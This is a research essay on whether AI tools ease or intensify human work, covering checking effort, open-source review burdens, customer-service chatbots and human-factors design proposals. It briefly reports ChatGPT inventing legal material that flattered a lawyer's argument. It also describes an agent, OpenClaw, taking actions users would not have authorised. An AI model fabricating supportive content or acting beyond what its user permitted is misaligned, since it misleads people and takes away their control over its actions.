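A task can be hard for a person to do, hard for a model to do, or hard to check. The tasks that are hard for people often differ from those that are hard for models. Margondai and colleagues describe ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that took people a median of about two minutes each. Leading AI systems solved fewer than 5% of them when the test came out in 2025. That same year, a Google model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which almost no one can do.

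The difficulty of checking is separate again, as these examples suggest:

| Task | Hard for a person? | Hard for a model at the time? | Hard to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand recommendation, 2023 | Moderately | Yes | Yes, because wrong answers read well |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, 2025 | No | Yes | No |
| Long-open problem, proof in Lean | Extremely | Sometimes | No, apart from the statement |
| Product strategy | Yes | Often unclear | Yes, perhaps for years |

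Polarisation is most plausible for tasks that are hard to check, because someone has to do the checking even when the output is right. AI can save a lot of effort on tasks that are hard for a person. If a task is hard for a model, attempts will fail, but a visible failure wastes little time and becomes less common as models improve.

A formal checker could greatly shorten the checking in the invented hard task from earlier, which took 240 minutes by hand. Instructing the AI takes 20 minutes, and a full human check takes 120 minutes. With a formal checker, suppose the person spends 5 minutes reading the statement while the AI retries any failures.

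| | Person checks everything | Formal checker |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the AI's attempts fail | 260 minutes | 25 minutes |
| The AI never fails | 140 minutes | 25 minutes |

A perfect model whose output still needs a full human check cuts the time for the hard task by 42%. AI therefore no longer adds effort, but the saving is only about half the 80% it achieved on the earlier easy task. With the formal checker, AI saves 90% on the hard task even if half of its attempts fail, which is more than it saved on the easy task and more than a perfect model saves without the checker.

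How long a check takes also depends on who does it. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (An, 2025) suggests that AI narrows the gap between experts and novices on routine tasks but widens it on complex ones, because experts recognise flawed output that novices accept. This is more a hypothesis than a finding, since it rests partly on informal observation of 10 to 20 colleagues at a software company.

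## Where the saved effort goes and who does the harder work

An experiment on a single task ends when the task does, so it can't show what people do with the time or effort AI saves them. They may rest, check their work more carefully, take on extra tasks, or pass more work to a colleague. Researchers have looked for these effects by surveying workers, observing an office, and counting what programmers do on GitHub, a website where people develop open-source software together.

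### Effort by kind of thinking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 real tasks they had done with it. For each, they rated how much effort six kinds of thinking had taken compared with doing the task without AI. They could skip any kind the task didn't involve.

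| Kind of thinking | Less effort with AI | About the same | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Organising and understanding ideas | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Evaluating and checking quality | 55% | 29% | 16% |

AI saved effort least often on evaluation and added it most often, as the human factors researchers would expect. It added effort to evaluation three to four times as often as to the other kinds of thinking. But even for evaluation, reports of less effort outnumbered reports of more effort by more than three to one.

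In their written answers, participants reported spending less effort gathering information and more verifying what the AI had told them. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws lost time checking them because it tended to invent material that supported the lawyer's argument. Participants also spent less effort solving problems and more fitting the AI's solutions into existing work, which one programmer found harder than writing the code without AI. More generally, people moved from doing a task to what Lee and colleagues call "stewardship", directing the AI and judging its output while remaining responsible for the result.

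Participants said they had done this extra work of thinking critically in about 59% of the examples. Each additional point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, roughly halved the odds that they said so. For example, someone with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking would have about a 43% chance if they trusted the AI one point more. Each additional point of confidence in their own ability raised the odds by about 30%, and people with more of this confidence also reported that evaluating the output took more effort.

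This looks like the earlier contrast between people who wear themselves out checking and people who hardly check at all. But it could also reflect differences between tasks, because people may be confident in AI mainly when a task is easy, and an easy task needs less critical thought whoever does it. Lee and colleagues did not measure how difficult the tasks were, and they say their analysis doesn't establish causes.

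Self-reports have other weaknesses. Participants had to imagine how much effort a task would have taken without AI, and METR's developers had badly misjudged a similar comparison. "Less effort" is also ambiguous, because the AI might have helped people think, done the thinking for them, or led them to stop thinking about the task. Some participants confused an easier task with easier critical thinking, often when they were happy with the output. The sample was also young, with 72% of participants under 35, and it included only tasks for which people had chosen to use AI, so it would have missed the hardest work of anyone who avoids AI for such work.

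The survey therefore can't show whether AI made hard tasks harder. It does suggest that most regular users find most of their AI-assisted tasks less effortful, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI normally adds effort. But the survey asked about one task at a time, so it doesn't measure how many tasks people then do.

### Filling the time again

Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, observed a 200-person US technology company for eight months and held more than 40 interviews there. Ye and Aruna Ranganathan, a Berkeley professor, report in *Harvard Business Review* on this ongoing research. They found that employees with AI worked faster, took on more kinds of work and worked during more hours of the day, often without anyone asking them to.

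In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, Ye described three ways this happened. People took on work that someone else would previously have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings or in the evening, so they lost some of the day's natural breaks. They also worked on several things at once, for instance by letting AI run in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting.

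This resembles the hypothetical 40-hour week in which the worker fills 16 free hours with more hard tasks, except that nobody at this company had to assign the extra work. It also supports the doubt about the lawyer who spends all eight hours on strategy, because workers who fill every pause have less chance to recover between demanding tasks.

Ye was most surprised by how people's accounts changed with the period they covered. When describing prompting and experimenting, people spoke of momentum and of being able to do more. When looking back over their work as a whole, some felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. If other workers are similar, a survey about individual tasks, like the one by Lee and colleagues, could show that AI saves effort even where people's jobs are becoming more exhausting.

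The evidence comes from one technology company, and without a comparison group it's hard to tell how much of the extra work was due to AI. The company may have got busier for other reasons, and its staff may be unusually keen to experiment. Ye also warns of a vicious cycle in which extra output becomes the expected amount, and tired people then make more mistakes. That prediction is reasonable, but the interview includes no measurements of errors or hours.

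Some software professionals said their employers had raised expectations, according to *Technostress in the Age of AI* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026). The study analysed written survey answers from 121 software professionals in 26 countries, collected up to the beginning of August 2026. One respondent's managers had assigned more work and given less time to do it because they thought AI made everything faster. Another respondent had taken over data science work after AI-related layoffs, much as the smaller crews on automated ships had more to do in port.

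Many respondents also described added effort. Of the 121, 59 said that AI created extra work or made their work more demanding, and 63 said it made software harder to understand, control or maintain. When asked how AI had changed their technical work, 58 described a shift from writing code to verifying and correcting it. One said that reviewing and debugging generated code was often "more mentally exhausting than writing it from scratch". Only 13 reported no difficult experience with AI.

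Those numbers look much worse than the ones from Lee and colleagues, but much of the difference comes from the questions. De Souza Santos and colleagues asked people to describe any experience in which AI had made their job more difficult, frustrating, overwhelming or stressful. Someone who saved an hour a day for four days and lost an hour on the fifth would describe the fifth. The answers therefore show what kinds of difficulty occur with recent tools, but not how often they occur or whether they outweigh the benefits. The sample is also not representative of the profession.

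Stress researchers often distinguish five ways in which technology causes strain. Four of them emerged from the answers in this study: overload, complexity, uncertainty and job insecurity. The fifth, work intruding on personal time, did not, although Ye saw people sending prompts in the evening. People who choose to do this may not think of it as a difficulty.

### When a colleague does the checking

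One participant in the survey by Lee and colleagues used ChatGPT to write marketing campaigns and left the checking to another part of the team. That saves effort if only the participant's work is measured, but whether it saves the team effort depends on how much work the checking takes.

Suppose ten programmers each write two changes a week, and one senior colleague reviews them all, spending 45 minutes on each. The reviews take 15 hours a week. If AI lets each programmer write four changes in the same time, the reviews take 30 hours. The programmers have doubled their output without working longer. No single review has become harder, but the reviewer now spends three-quarters of a 40-hour week on reviews, up from under half.

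Open-source software is a good place to look for this effect because anyone can propose a change, and the whole exchange is public. A maintainer, usually an experienced contributor, reviews each proposal, called a pull request, and decides whether to merge it. In a 2020 Linux Foundation survey, contributors said that maintenance and other housekeeping already took more of their time than they wanted.

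In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied open-source projects owned by Microsoft. GitHub released a limited preview of Copilot in June 2021 and endorsed it for five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. They compared projects in those languages with projects in seven others, such as Java and C++, from a year before the release to a year after. If activity rose by 10% in the endorsed languages and by 6% in the others, they would attribute the difference of about 4 percentage points to Copilot. They couldn't see who used Copilot, but they chose Microsoft's projects because contributors there were more likely to have access.

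In the endorsed languages, contributors submitted about 4% more pull requests and 18% more lines of code. For a given number of pull requests, they also made 2.4% more revisions after submitting them, which suggests the initial code was slightly further from what the maintainers wanted.

The changes differed widely between contributors. Xu and colleagues divided 1,699 contributors into quarters by how many commits, or saved sets of edits, they had made before the preview, and called the most active quarter the core developers. The figures below are the estimated effects of Copilot on each group.

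| Earlier activity | Commits | Pull requests submitted | Pull requests reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +43.5% | +17.7% | +1.0% |
| Second quarter | +11.8% | +7.9% | +1.2% |
| Third quarter | −3.7% | +3.8% | −0.7% |
| Core developers | −19.3% | +6.7% | +6.5% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped less experienced people contribute more, and that core developers wrote less code because they had more to review. If so, AI made work easier for less experienced people but gave core developers more of the work that required the most expertise.

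The table supports some parts of that account better than others. The fall in core developers' commits and the rise among the least active are both statistically clear. The 6.5% rise in reviews is less certain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 14%. The evidence is firmer that core developers reviewed work in about 5% more projects. They also did not submit fewer pull requests of their own.

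The extra reviews are also too few to explain the drop in commits. Core developers at Microsoft averaged 976 commits and 166 reviews a year before the preview. Xu and colleagues estimate that each now does about 10 more reviews and makes 164 fewer commits. Reviewing could explain the drop only if each extra review took as long as 16 commits. Core developers may instead have put more code into each commit, which would fit with them submitting as many pull requests as before.

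Another possible cause is regression to the mean. With or without a new tool, people selected for being unusually active one year tend to be less active the next, and the least active tend to become more active. Comparing each group with equally active people in the other seven languages would remove this effect. The paper reports separate estimates for each group, but its equations don't clearly include such a comparison.

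The Copilot preview is also old by the standards of AI tools. It completed a few lines at a time, so the results can't show what happens when contributors use agents that write whole features.

### Evidence that maintainers do less managing

A larger study, *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024), points the other way. It followed open-source developers who received free access to Copilot. According to LaMontagne's *Beyond Productivity*, the study covered more than 187,000 developers between 2022 and 2024. Among those with free access, coding's share of their activity rose by 12%, while the share for managerial tasks, which included reviewing other people's requests for changes, fell by 25%. Two of the paper's five authors worked for Microsoft and GitHub, which sell Copilot.

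These figures are shares, so they don't directly show how much reviewing people did. If a developer's total activity rose by a third, a 25% fall in the managerial share would leave the amount of managerial work unchanged. The two studies also estimate different effects. Hoffmann and colleagues look at what happens to a developer who gets the tool, while Xu and colleagues look at what happens to experienced developers when people around them may have it too. A maintainer could save time with Copilot and still have a longer queue to review because other contributors are using it.

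Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the shift partly to people working more on their own. A developer with a question could ask Copilot instead of a colleague, so experienced people are interrupted less. The effects were larger for developers of lower ability, who had presumably asked for the most help. A fair account of how AI affects senior staff should include both the questions they no longer have to answer and the additional code they have to review.

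Newer tools produce much more code that someone has to deal with. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete increased their commits by 40%. With interactive agents the cumulative increase was 140%, and with autonomous agents it was 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (versions published for others to use) by 30%.

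At those rates, each release now has more than twice as many commits behind it as before. Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the gap to bottlenecks in the human work that follows coding, which AI-written code can't easily replace. This is indirect evidence that reviewers and testers have more to handle, although the commits might also be smaller, or developers might abandon much of the code before anyone reviews it. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total use did not, so some of the extra work may have gone into software that few people wanted.

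Submissions that contain no usable code can also overload maintainers. In January 2026 the cURL project, which makes software for transferring data, stopped paying outsiders to report security flaws. AI-generated reports had taken up a lot of the maintainers' attention and revealed very few real problems.

### GitHub's AI reviewer

If AI lengthens the queue of pull requests awaiting review, it might also help to clear it. In February 2025, GitHub released an AI reviewer that comments on pull requests and suggests corrections, while a human maintainer still decides whether to merge them. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied its effects in 3,937 projects written mainly in Python. They compared 689 maintainers who began using it with 1,902 who did not, using data from March 2024 to February 2026.

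After adopting the AI reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, and each pull request had about 14% more review comments. People submitted many more changes in the first month, but their submissions soon fell and eventually dropped below the comparison group's. Submissions from bots rose steadily.

The maintainers' workload may have grown less than these figures suggest. Pull requests from people had about 14% fewer added lines and 34% fewer changed files. Maintainers reviewed about 8% more of them, so multiplying the changes in size and number gives a rough estimate of 7% fewer lines of human-submitted code to review in total. Several small changes are usually easier to understand than one large one, although each also interrupts the maintainer. Xu, Medappa and Tunc did not measure how long the reviews took or how demanding they were.

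They did measure how quickly maintainers merged the changes. At any given moment, maintainers were about 4% more likely to merge a person's pull request if the AI had reviewed it, but about 21% less likely to merge a bot's if the AI had reviewed it.

Most of the bots in the second figure were simple programs that follow fixed rules, for instance to update the other software a project relies on. Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts were AI agents, and they submitted 1.7% of all pull requests. Code that a person generated with AI and submitted under their own name counted as human. The results therefore don't show whether AI-written code takes longer to review.

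The size of a change matters more directly for task polarisation. In an analysis that took size into account, AI review raised the chance of merging by about 16% for a change of average size, and each doubling in size reduced that advantage by about 2 percentage points. A change ten times the average size would still have an advantage of about 8%. AI review therefore helps more with small changes than with large ones, but the difference grows slowly. There is no sign that it slows the merging of large changes until they are more than a hundred times the average size, and few if any ordinary pull requests are that large.

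This fits the milder version of polarisation, but size is a crude measure of difficulty. A change to three lines of security code may need more thought than a thousand lines of routine tests. Faster merging also doesn't mean better reviewing, because a maintainer who trusts the AI's comments too much will merge faster and miss more faults.

### Who chooses to use the tool

Maintainers chose to adopt the AI reviewer rather than being assigned it at random, and they are most likely to want help when their projects are growing or they expect a rush of submissions. They would then have more to review after adopting the tool even if it had no effect on contributors. The burst of submissions in the first month might reflect contributors' enthusiasm for faster feedback, as Xu, Medappa and Tunc suggest, but a maintainer who turned on the AI reviewer just before a big release would see the same burst.

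The comparison of merging speeds has a similar problem, because the AI reviewer examines only some of the pull requests in a project. A maintainer might merge a bot's routine update without a review and request one only when the update looks risky. The bot pull requests that the AI reviewed would then take longer to merge because they were more troublesome to begin with.

Xu, Medappa and Tunc tried to reduce these problems. They left out the first pull request the AI reviewed for each maintainer, and got similar results when they excluded owners' work on their own projects. Those checks address owners who create their own workload, but not owners who adopt the tool because a busy period is coming. Another check used the share of each maintainer's pull requests that the AI had reviewed. It gave a larger estimate for human submissions, but the reported standard error is larger than the estimate,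 so the check adds little reassurance.

The older study of Microsoft's projects is less exposed to this kind of bias, because GitHub chose which languages to endorse and a busy maintainer could hardly rewrite a Java project in Python to get Copilot. The study's weakness is its age. A fairly convincing study of experienced developers' workload today would give the AI reviewer to randomly chosen projects and record both the time maintainers spend and the number of pull requests they handle.

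### What reaches people after the chatbot

People often claim that customer service chatbots answer the simple queries and leave human agents with only the hard ones. This would be a composition effect, but there is little measured evidence for it.

In *Helper or Troublemaker?*, Li, Cai and Liu (2025) analysed records from a large airline that introduced an AI agent to work alongside its human agents. They found no significant change in the length of calls to human agents, although the average call should have become longer if the AI had removed only the quick queries. They also found that customers became less likely to complain.

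But the average call length can stay the same while the mix of calls becomes harder. Suppose human agents take 60 easy calls of 4 minutes and 40 hard calls of 10 minutes, for an average of 6.4 minutes. A chatbot then resolves half of the easy calls and saves the agents a minute on each remaining call by collecting the customer's details first. The average is still about 6.4 minutes, but hard calls now make up 57% of the agents' calls, up from 40%.

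| | Before the chatbot | After the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Easy calls | 60 of 4 minutes | 30 of 3 minutes |
| Hard calls | 40 of 10 minutes | 40 of 9 minutes |
| Average call | 6.4 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
| Total time | 640 minutes | 450 minutes |
| Share of time on hard calls | 63% | 80% |

Each hard call has become shorter, and the agents together have 30% less work. If the company keeps all of them, they have more time between calls. If it cuts the staff by 30%, those who remain are as busy as before and spend four-fifths of their time on hard calls. The same chatbot could therefore make the job easier or more draining depending on how many agents the company keeps, which can't be determined from call lengths.

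Li, Cai and Liu also found that the effect on human workload varied with the type of task, and that customers raised more new topics when they then spoke to a human agent. The agent therefore has to handle new questions as well as those the AI failed to resolve. For example, a customer whose question about changing a booking was partly answered by the AI may also ask the agent for a refund.

A chatbot that fails can make the next conversation harder too. Zhang and Narayandas ran a year-long randomised experiment on AI-suggested replies, covering 138 customer service agents and more than 250,000 online chats. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, agents with the suggestions replied 22% faster, and their messages scored higher for empathy and information. But when customers had just come from an unsuccessful chatbot, agents had to win back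 their trust, and very fast replies made them suspect they were still talking to a chatbot. Slower replies improved these customers' mood.

The same experiment offers some evidence on hard conversations. Customers who wanted to cancel a subscription became noticeably more positive when agents had AI suggestions. Customers complaining again about the same problem barely became more positive, because their complaints came from faults such as repeated delivery failures, which no reply from an agent could repair. As with the rarest problems in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, AI gave little help with these complaints, but there is little sign that it made them harder to handle.

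Neither the airline study nor the chat experiment shows how difficult the cases left to human agents were. Call length, speed and customers' mood all depend on difficulty, but also on many other things. A company could measure difficulty directly by having experienced agents rate a random sample of queries before the chatbot answers any of them, then tracking which ones reach a person. If it also asked agents how tired they were at the end of a shift, and recorded how many it employed before and after introducing the chatbot, it could distinguish a harder mix of cases from a heavier workload.

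## Safeguards in how tools present and divide the work

Better design could remove some of the extra effort that AI adds to hard work, much as loading routes automatically saved Chandra's pilots from retyping. Simkute and colleagues take five proposals from human factors research: clear task allocation, continuous feedback, personalisation, ecological interface design and better-timed interruptions. They did not test them, but other researchers have since tried versions of several of these proposals with AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own.

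### Deciding beforehand who does what

Clear task allocation has been proposed as a direct response to polarisation. Before starting, the user decides which parts of a job the tool does alone and which it only advises on. This is meant to reduce supervision, since having to keep working out what the tool is doing and whether to step in is an extra task. A programmer might let a coding agent write boilerplate unaided but only discuss the overall design with it. A writer might have an agent format the references and ask questions about the argument, but not draft any of it.

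The invented hard task from earlier took 240 minutes by hand and 260 with AI. Suppose 80 of the 240 minutes are routine work, which AI cuts to a fifth, as it did with the easy tasks. If the person hands over only that part, the task takes 16 + 160 = 176 minutes, so AI saves time instead of adding it. But the demanding part rises from 67% of the working time to 91%. A good allocation can therefore remove added effort and strengthen the composition effect at the same time.

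Simkute and colleagues support the proposal with older research, including a finding that pilots performed better in a cockpit simulator when designers reduced their work to a single loop. They cite no source for this finding, but the nearest match in Bainbridge is Ephrath and Young's autopilot experiment. If that is the source, it supports helping people when they are busy rather than dividing tasks clearly.

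Feng, August and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing the proposal with *Cocoa*, a document editor for researchers in which an AI agent proposes a plan as a list of steps. The user can edit the steps, assign each one to the agent or to themselves, and correct the result of one step before the agent starts the next. Sixteen researchers used Cocoa for a task from their own projects and an ordinary chatbot built on the same agent for a comparable task.

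The researchers rated Cocoa easier to steer than the chatbot, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3. Their ratings for ease of use and for how useful the results were did not differ significantly. With Cocoa, they spent 34% of the session inspecting output, compared with 54% with the chatbot, and 15% correcting or adding to it, compared with 3%. Planning, inspecting and correcting or adding to output together took up 70% of the session with Cocoa, only slightly less than the 75% with the chatbot. The study did not measure strain.

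In the lab, most participants gave the agent nearly every step, even the high-level ones that Cocoa had assigned to participants by default. One said there wasn't time to do their own steps. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on real projects, they kept more of the work, such as strategic decisions, close reading and working out what was new about their research. They were left with the hardest steps, as the composition effect predicts, but they had chosen to keep them.

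Users of other agents have less control. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes 20 students who did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. They couldn't inspect its planned actions in advance or set permissions for each action. They were less unhappy about its errors than about actions they would not have authorised, a reaction the paper calls "delegation regret". *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that people judge separately how much work an AI should do, how much it should lead and who should make the important decisions. It recommends approval points that users can set differently for each task or stage. These studies are good evidence that people want to control how work is divided, but not that this control makes hard work less demanding.

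### What it costs to stay involved

Every approval point adds work for the user. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured this burden with 248 people, who used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could supervise and correct each step, some could do both, and the rest had to accept whatever the agent did. The table compares how often the task came out right when people could do neither and when they could do both.

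| Task | Complexity | Agent's plan | Agent alone | Person edits and supervises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Simple | Flawed | 0% | 13% |
| Set alarms | Simple | Correct | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Simple | Correct | 98% | 90% |
| Pay a credit card | Complex | Flawed | 78% | 75% |
| Arrange a repair | Complex | Flawed | 44% | 52% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Complex | Correct | 6% | 22% |

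Across all six tasks, success rose only from 54% to 56%, not a significant difference. Involvement helped most where the agent would otherwise have failed. In the currency task, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step, so it always missed one unless somebody split the step. In the trip task, it tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. But people also damaged good plans. The alarm task failed more often when they edited its correct plan.

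Averaging the rows by complexity shows that human involvement raised success on the complex tasks from 43% to 50% and lowered it on the simple ones from 64% to 62%. This tentatively suggests leaving simple tasks to the agent and saving human attention for complex ones, but there were only three tasks of each kind, and He and colleagues did not test this comparison.

Participants who could edit the plan reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who did both took about ten minutes longer in a study meant to last half an hour. Among participants who saw a flawed plan and could not edit it, 79% to 97% trusted it, depending on the task and group. Those who could edit the plans were not significantly better at judging them. Someone who can't recognise a bad plan will also find it hard to decide in advance which tasks need supervision.

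### The objection to dividing work by strengths

Simkute and colleagues say clear allocation divides work "according to the respective strengths and weaknesses of humans and automated systems". Bainbridge had already criticised this approach, known as a "Fitts list" because it starts from a list of what people and machines each do best. Drawing on Wiener and Curry and on William Rouse, she argued that such a list leaves out how the person and the computer work together, and how the person stays skilled and motivated. Safety and human factors researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods later raised the same objection.

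Carefully dividing work by strengths can recreate the arbitrary collection of leftover tasks that Bainbridge warned about. An analyst might give an AI agent the reading, the calculations and the first draft, and keep the conclusion. Each choice is sensible if AI is good at the first three and the analyst is good at the last. But the analyst used to reach conclusions partly by noticing things while reading and calculating. Now they have to judge evidence they have barely seen, much like Bainbridge's plant operator.

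Handing over the routine third of the hard task saved 64 minutes. That saving disappears if the person understands the problem less well as a result and the remaining 160 minutes of work take 40% longer.

Defenders of allocation can reply that the division of work doesn't have to be fixed or follow a list of what people and machines do best. The analyst could keep some of the reading because it helps with the conclusion, even if AI reads faster. In interviews before they built Cocoa, Feng and colleagues found that researchers kept some tasks because they were better at them than an agent. They kept others, such as reading important papers to develop their judgement, because they valued doing them. Participants also reassigned steps as they went. One kept later steps because those involved the main new idea, while another would have given the agent more of the work early in a project.

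That is a good answer for people who have the time and freedom to choose. The lab participants had the same choice but gave almost everything to the agent because they were short of time. Office workers with a deadline may well do the same, and employers may make the choice for them.

### Letting the allocation change with the workload

In adaptive automation, the machine takes on more work when a person's workload peaks and hands work back when it falls. This is the reverse of Wiener's clumsy automation, because it helps during busy periods. For example, a customer service tool could start answering routine messages when an employee has five waiting and stop when the queue is clear.

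Bainbridge describes a 1979 experiment by Chu and Rouse that used a similar rule. The computer took over decisions as soon as one other task was waiting if operators were controlling a process by hand, but only once three were waiting if an autopilot was controlling it. Simkute and colleagues report that an arrangement of this kind reduced workload.

The effect also depends on why the person is busy. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots with an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, presumably because the autopilot was handling those conditions. They planned more in emergencies with the aircraft itself, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think.

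A US Navy research programme tested handing work back to people. In *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, edited by Morrison (1993), Parasuraman, Mouloua and colleagues describe an experiment with 18 non-pilots. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulator while automation monitored the engines for faults. The automation sometimes missed faults, which the participants were supposed to catch. In the first 40 minutes, they caught only about 35% of them.

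Some participants then had to watch for faults by themselves for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In the next ten minutes, they caught about 60% of the faults the automation missed, compared with about 30% for people whose monitoring had stayed automated. The benefit faded, but in another experiment a second period of manual monitoring restored it. Experienced pilots caught more faults overall and also improved after monitoring manually.

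These results support giving people regular practice at a task they are supposed to supervise. They don't show that extra help at busy moments reduces strain, because the experimenters changed the allocation on a schedule or after poor performance, not when workload peaked. A tool that took over a task during every busy period might leave people worse at checking that task.

Unexpected handovers are the other risk. Bainbridge notes that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling even when they choose the moment themselves. The Navy researchers therefore warned participants before the computer changed the allocation. In another experiment reported in Morrison's collection, participants controlled the changes in some sessions and the computer did in others. In preliminary results, performance fell slightly in both cases, but less when participants were in control. People also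 did worse the more often control switched.

A drawback of leaving the decision to the person is that they must make it when they are busiest. Sinaiko, whom Bainbridge quotes, observed that people were willing to let a computer assign tasks when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. A reasonable compromise would be for the user to set the rule in advance, such as the threshold of five waiting messages, and for the tool to announce each switch before making it.

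That still requires a good measure of workload. Software can easily count messages, but three difficult complaints may take more effort than twenty simple questions. The experiments described here used simulated control tasks with clear measures of performance, so they offer little guidance on when an AI agent should step in to help someone write a report.

### Feedback about what the system is doing

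People can't share work sensibly with a machine if they don't know what it is doing. To restore some of the user's situational awareness, Simkute and colleagues propose that AI tools continuously show which parts of the input they are using, how they have interpreted the request, and what they are doing in response. For example, a coding agent might restate the request in a sentence, list the files it has read, and point out when it departs from the plan.

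Norman gives the best argument for this. He describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated, without alerting the crew, until it no longer could. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman asks what would have happened if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead. Either way, the captain would have delegated the flying, but a first officer would probably have remarked on having to correct more and more, and the crew would have looked for the cause.

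From this, Norman concludes that the problem is poor feedback, not automation as such. He also describes a 1979 commuter aircraft crash on Cape Cod that didn't involve automation. The captain became incapacitated, and the first officer didn't realise because this captain rarely answered anyway. When United Airlines had captains feign subtle incapacitation in a simulator, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. These cases show that people can lose track of a situation without any automation. But automation may still make poor feedback more common because, as Norman points out, a machine can work without reporting what it is doing, so designers have little reason to add feedback.

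Giving people more information doesn't ensure that they notice a problem. The autopilots in Norman's examples physically moved the control wheel, so the crews could in principle have seen them compensating. Norman also took part in an informal simulator replay of another incident, a fuel leak. The second officer in the replay had read the accident report but still overlooked the wheel's position. People could miss the important entry in a complete log of an AI agent's actions in the same way, because it would look like all the others.

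Norman wanted machines to comment on what was unusual, as a colleague would, but admitted that nobody knew how to build one that did so without nagging. Language-model agents remove part of this difficulty because they can describe their work in ordinary sentences, but they still have to choose the right thing to mention and describe it accurately. The message "I have now tried four fixes for this error" might prompt a programmer to step in, while a message after every file probably wouldn't.

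*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that agrees a plan with the user and then displays a progress bar of completed steps. The paper hypothesises that people could then watch the agent less closely. But the bar only counts completed steps, so it would read 80% after eight of ten even if the third step was wrong and the next five relied on it.

In the week-long trial of Cocoa, several researchers asked for more feedback about what the agent was using. One couldn't tell that it was drawing on their other plans, which the document did not show. Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* could read the agent's whole plan, but most still trusted the flawed ones. Showing people an agent's plan can correct misunderstandings about the request, but they may need other help, such as highlighting of doubtful output, to notice bad work.

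### Fitting the tool to the person

Personalisation is meant to reduce the work of adapting to the tool. Simkute and colleagues suggest letting users choose when they receive help, what context the tool can read, and how much it produces. A programmer might ask for single lines during "acceleration" and for several approaches to a problem during "exploration". A novice might want no help until they have tried the problem themselves.

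The evidence for personalisation is suggestive. According to Simkute and colleagues, creative writers who chose when to get feedback from AI relied on it less, and kept more of their own creativity, than those who received AI-written text. But the groups differed in both their control over the help and the kind of help they got, so it isn't clear that personalisation made the difference. In Feng and colleagues' trial of Cocoa, people wanted short, partial plans for brainstorming and full plans for reviewing literature, which suggests that a tool should adapt to the stage of the work as well as to the person.

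Adjusting settings takes effort too, as the physicians with adjustable monitors found, so the tool could instead adjust itself. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) explores modelling users to offer AI help when they are mentally overloaded. But Bainbridge warned that nobody knew how confusing operators would find displays that changed without their control. She also doubted that a display should depend on a person's overall skill, because the same person may act by reflex in a familiar situation but have to reason in an uncertain one.

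Experience with AI is also a poor reason to relax supervision. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people with more experience of automated assistants trusted the agent more but were slightly worse at judging whether its results were right (a weak correlation, about −0.2). A tool that showed regular users fewer warnings could be taking them away from people who need them at least as much as beginners do.

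### Showing how the work fits together

Ecological interface design means building a display around the structure of the work and the way people in that field perceive it. Simkute and colleagues give three principles:

- People should be able to see and control things in the same place, using clear signals in real time.
- Cues on the screen should correspond consistently to the constraints of the work.
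- The display should show the system's key relationships directly, so that users can easily form a correct picture of how it works.

Ecological interfaces target two mechanisms, poor situational awareness and the disruption of familiar ways of working. Suppose an agent is changing a company's payroll program. An ecological interface might show a map of the program, where the programmer could inspect or undo each change where it applies. The same symbol would always mark a rule the program must obey, such as total pay equalling salary plus bonuses. Lines would connect a changed part to everything that depends on it. With a plain list of edited files, the programmer has to work out those connections from memory.

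Simkute and colleagues cite studies in which ecological design reduced workload and improved performance in aviation risk management, medicine and automation-assisted driving. They give no figures, so it's hard to tell how large the benefits were or whether they were greatest on difficult tasks. There appears to be no published trial of the approach with generative AI, which makes it the least tested of the five proposals in this setting. Cocoa lets users correct a step's results next to the plan, which follows part of the first principle, but its designers drew on computational notebooks, documents that combine code with its results.

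The approach may also be hard to transfer. Designers can show a power plant's physical limits or a payroll program's rules on a screen, but a product strategy has few constraints that anyone could state precisely, and such tasks are among the hardest to check. A display also has to suit the specialists who use it. Simkute and colleagues mention AI explanations that confused expert dermatologists by including irrelevant details, such as the texture of the surrounding skin.

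Bainbridge raised two further doubts about displays that fit a task closely. A display that is ideal in normal conditions may hide the start of abnormal ones. People also remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning, so a display that makes everything obvious could leave them knowing less about the system when it fails.

### Choosing when to interrupt

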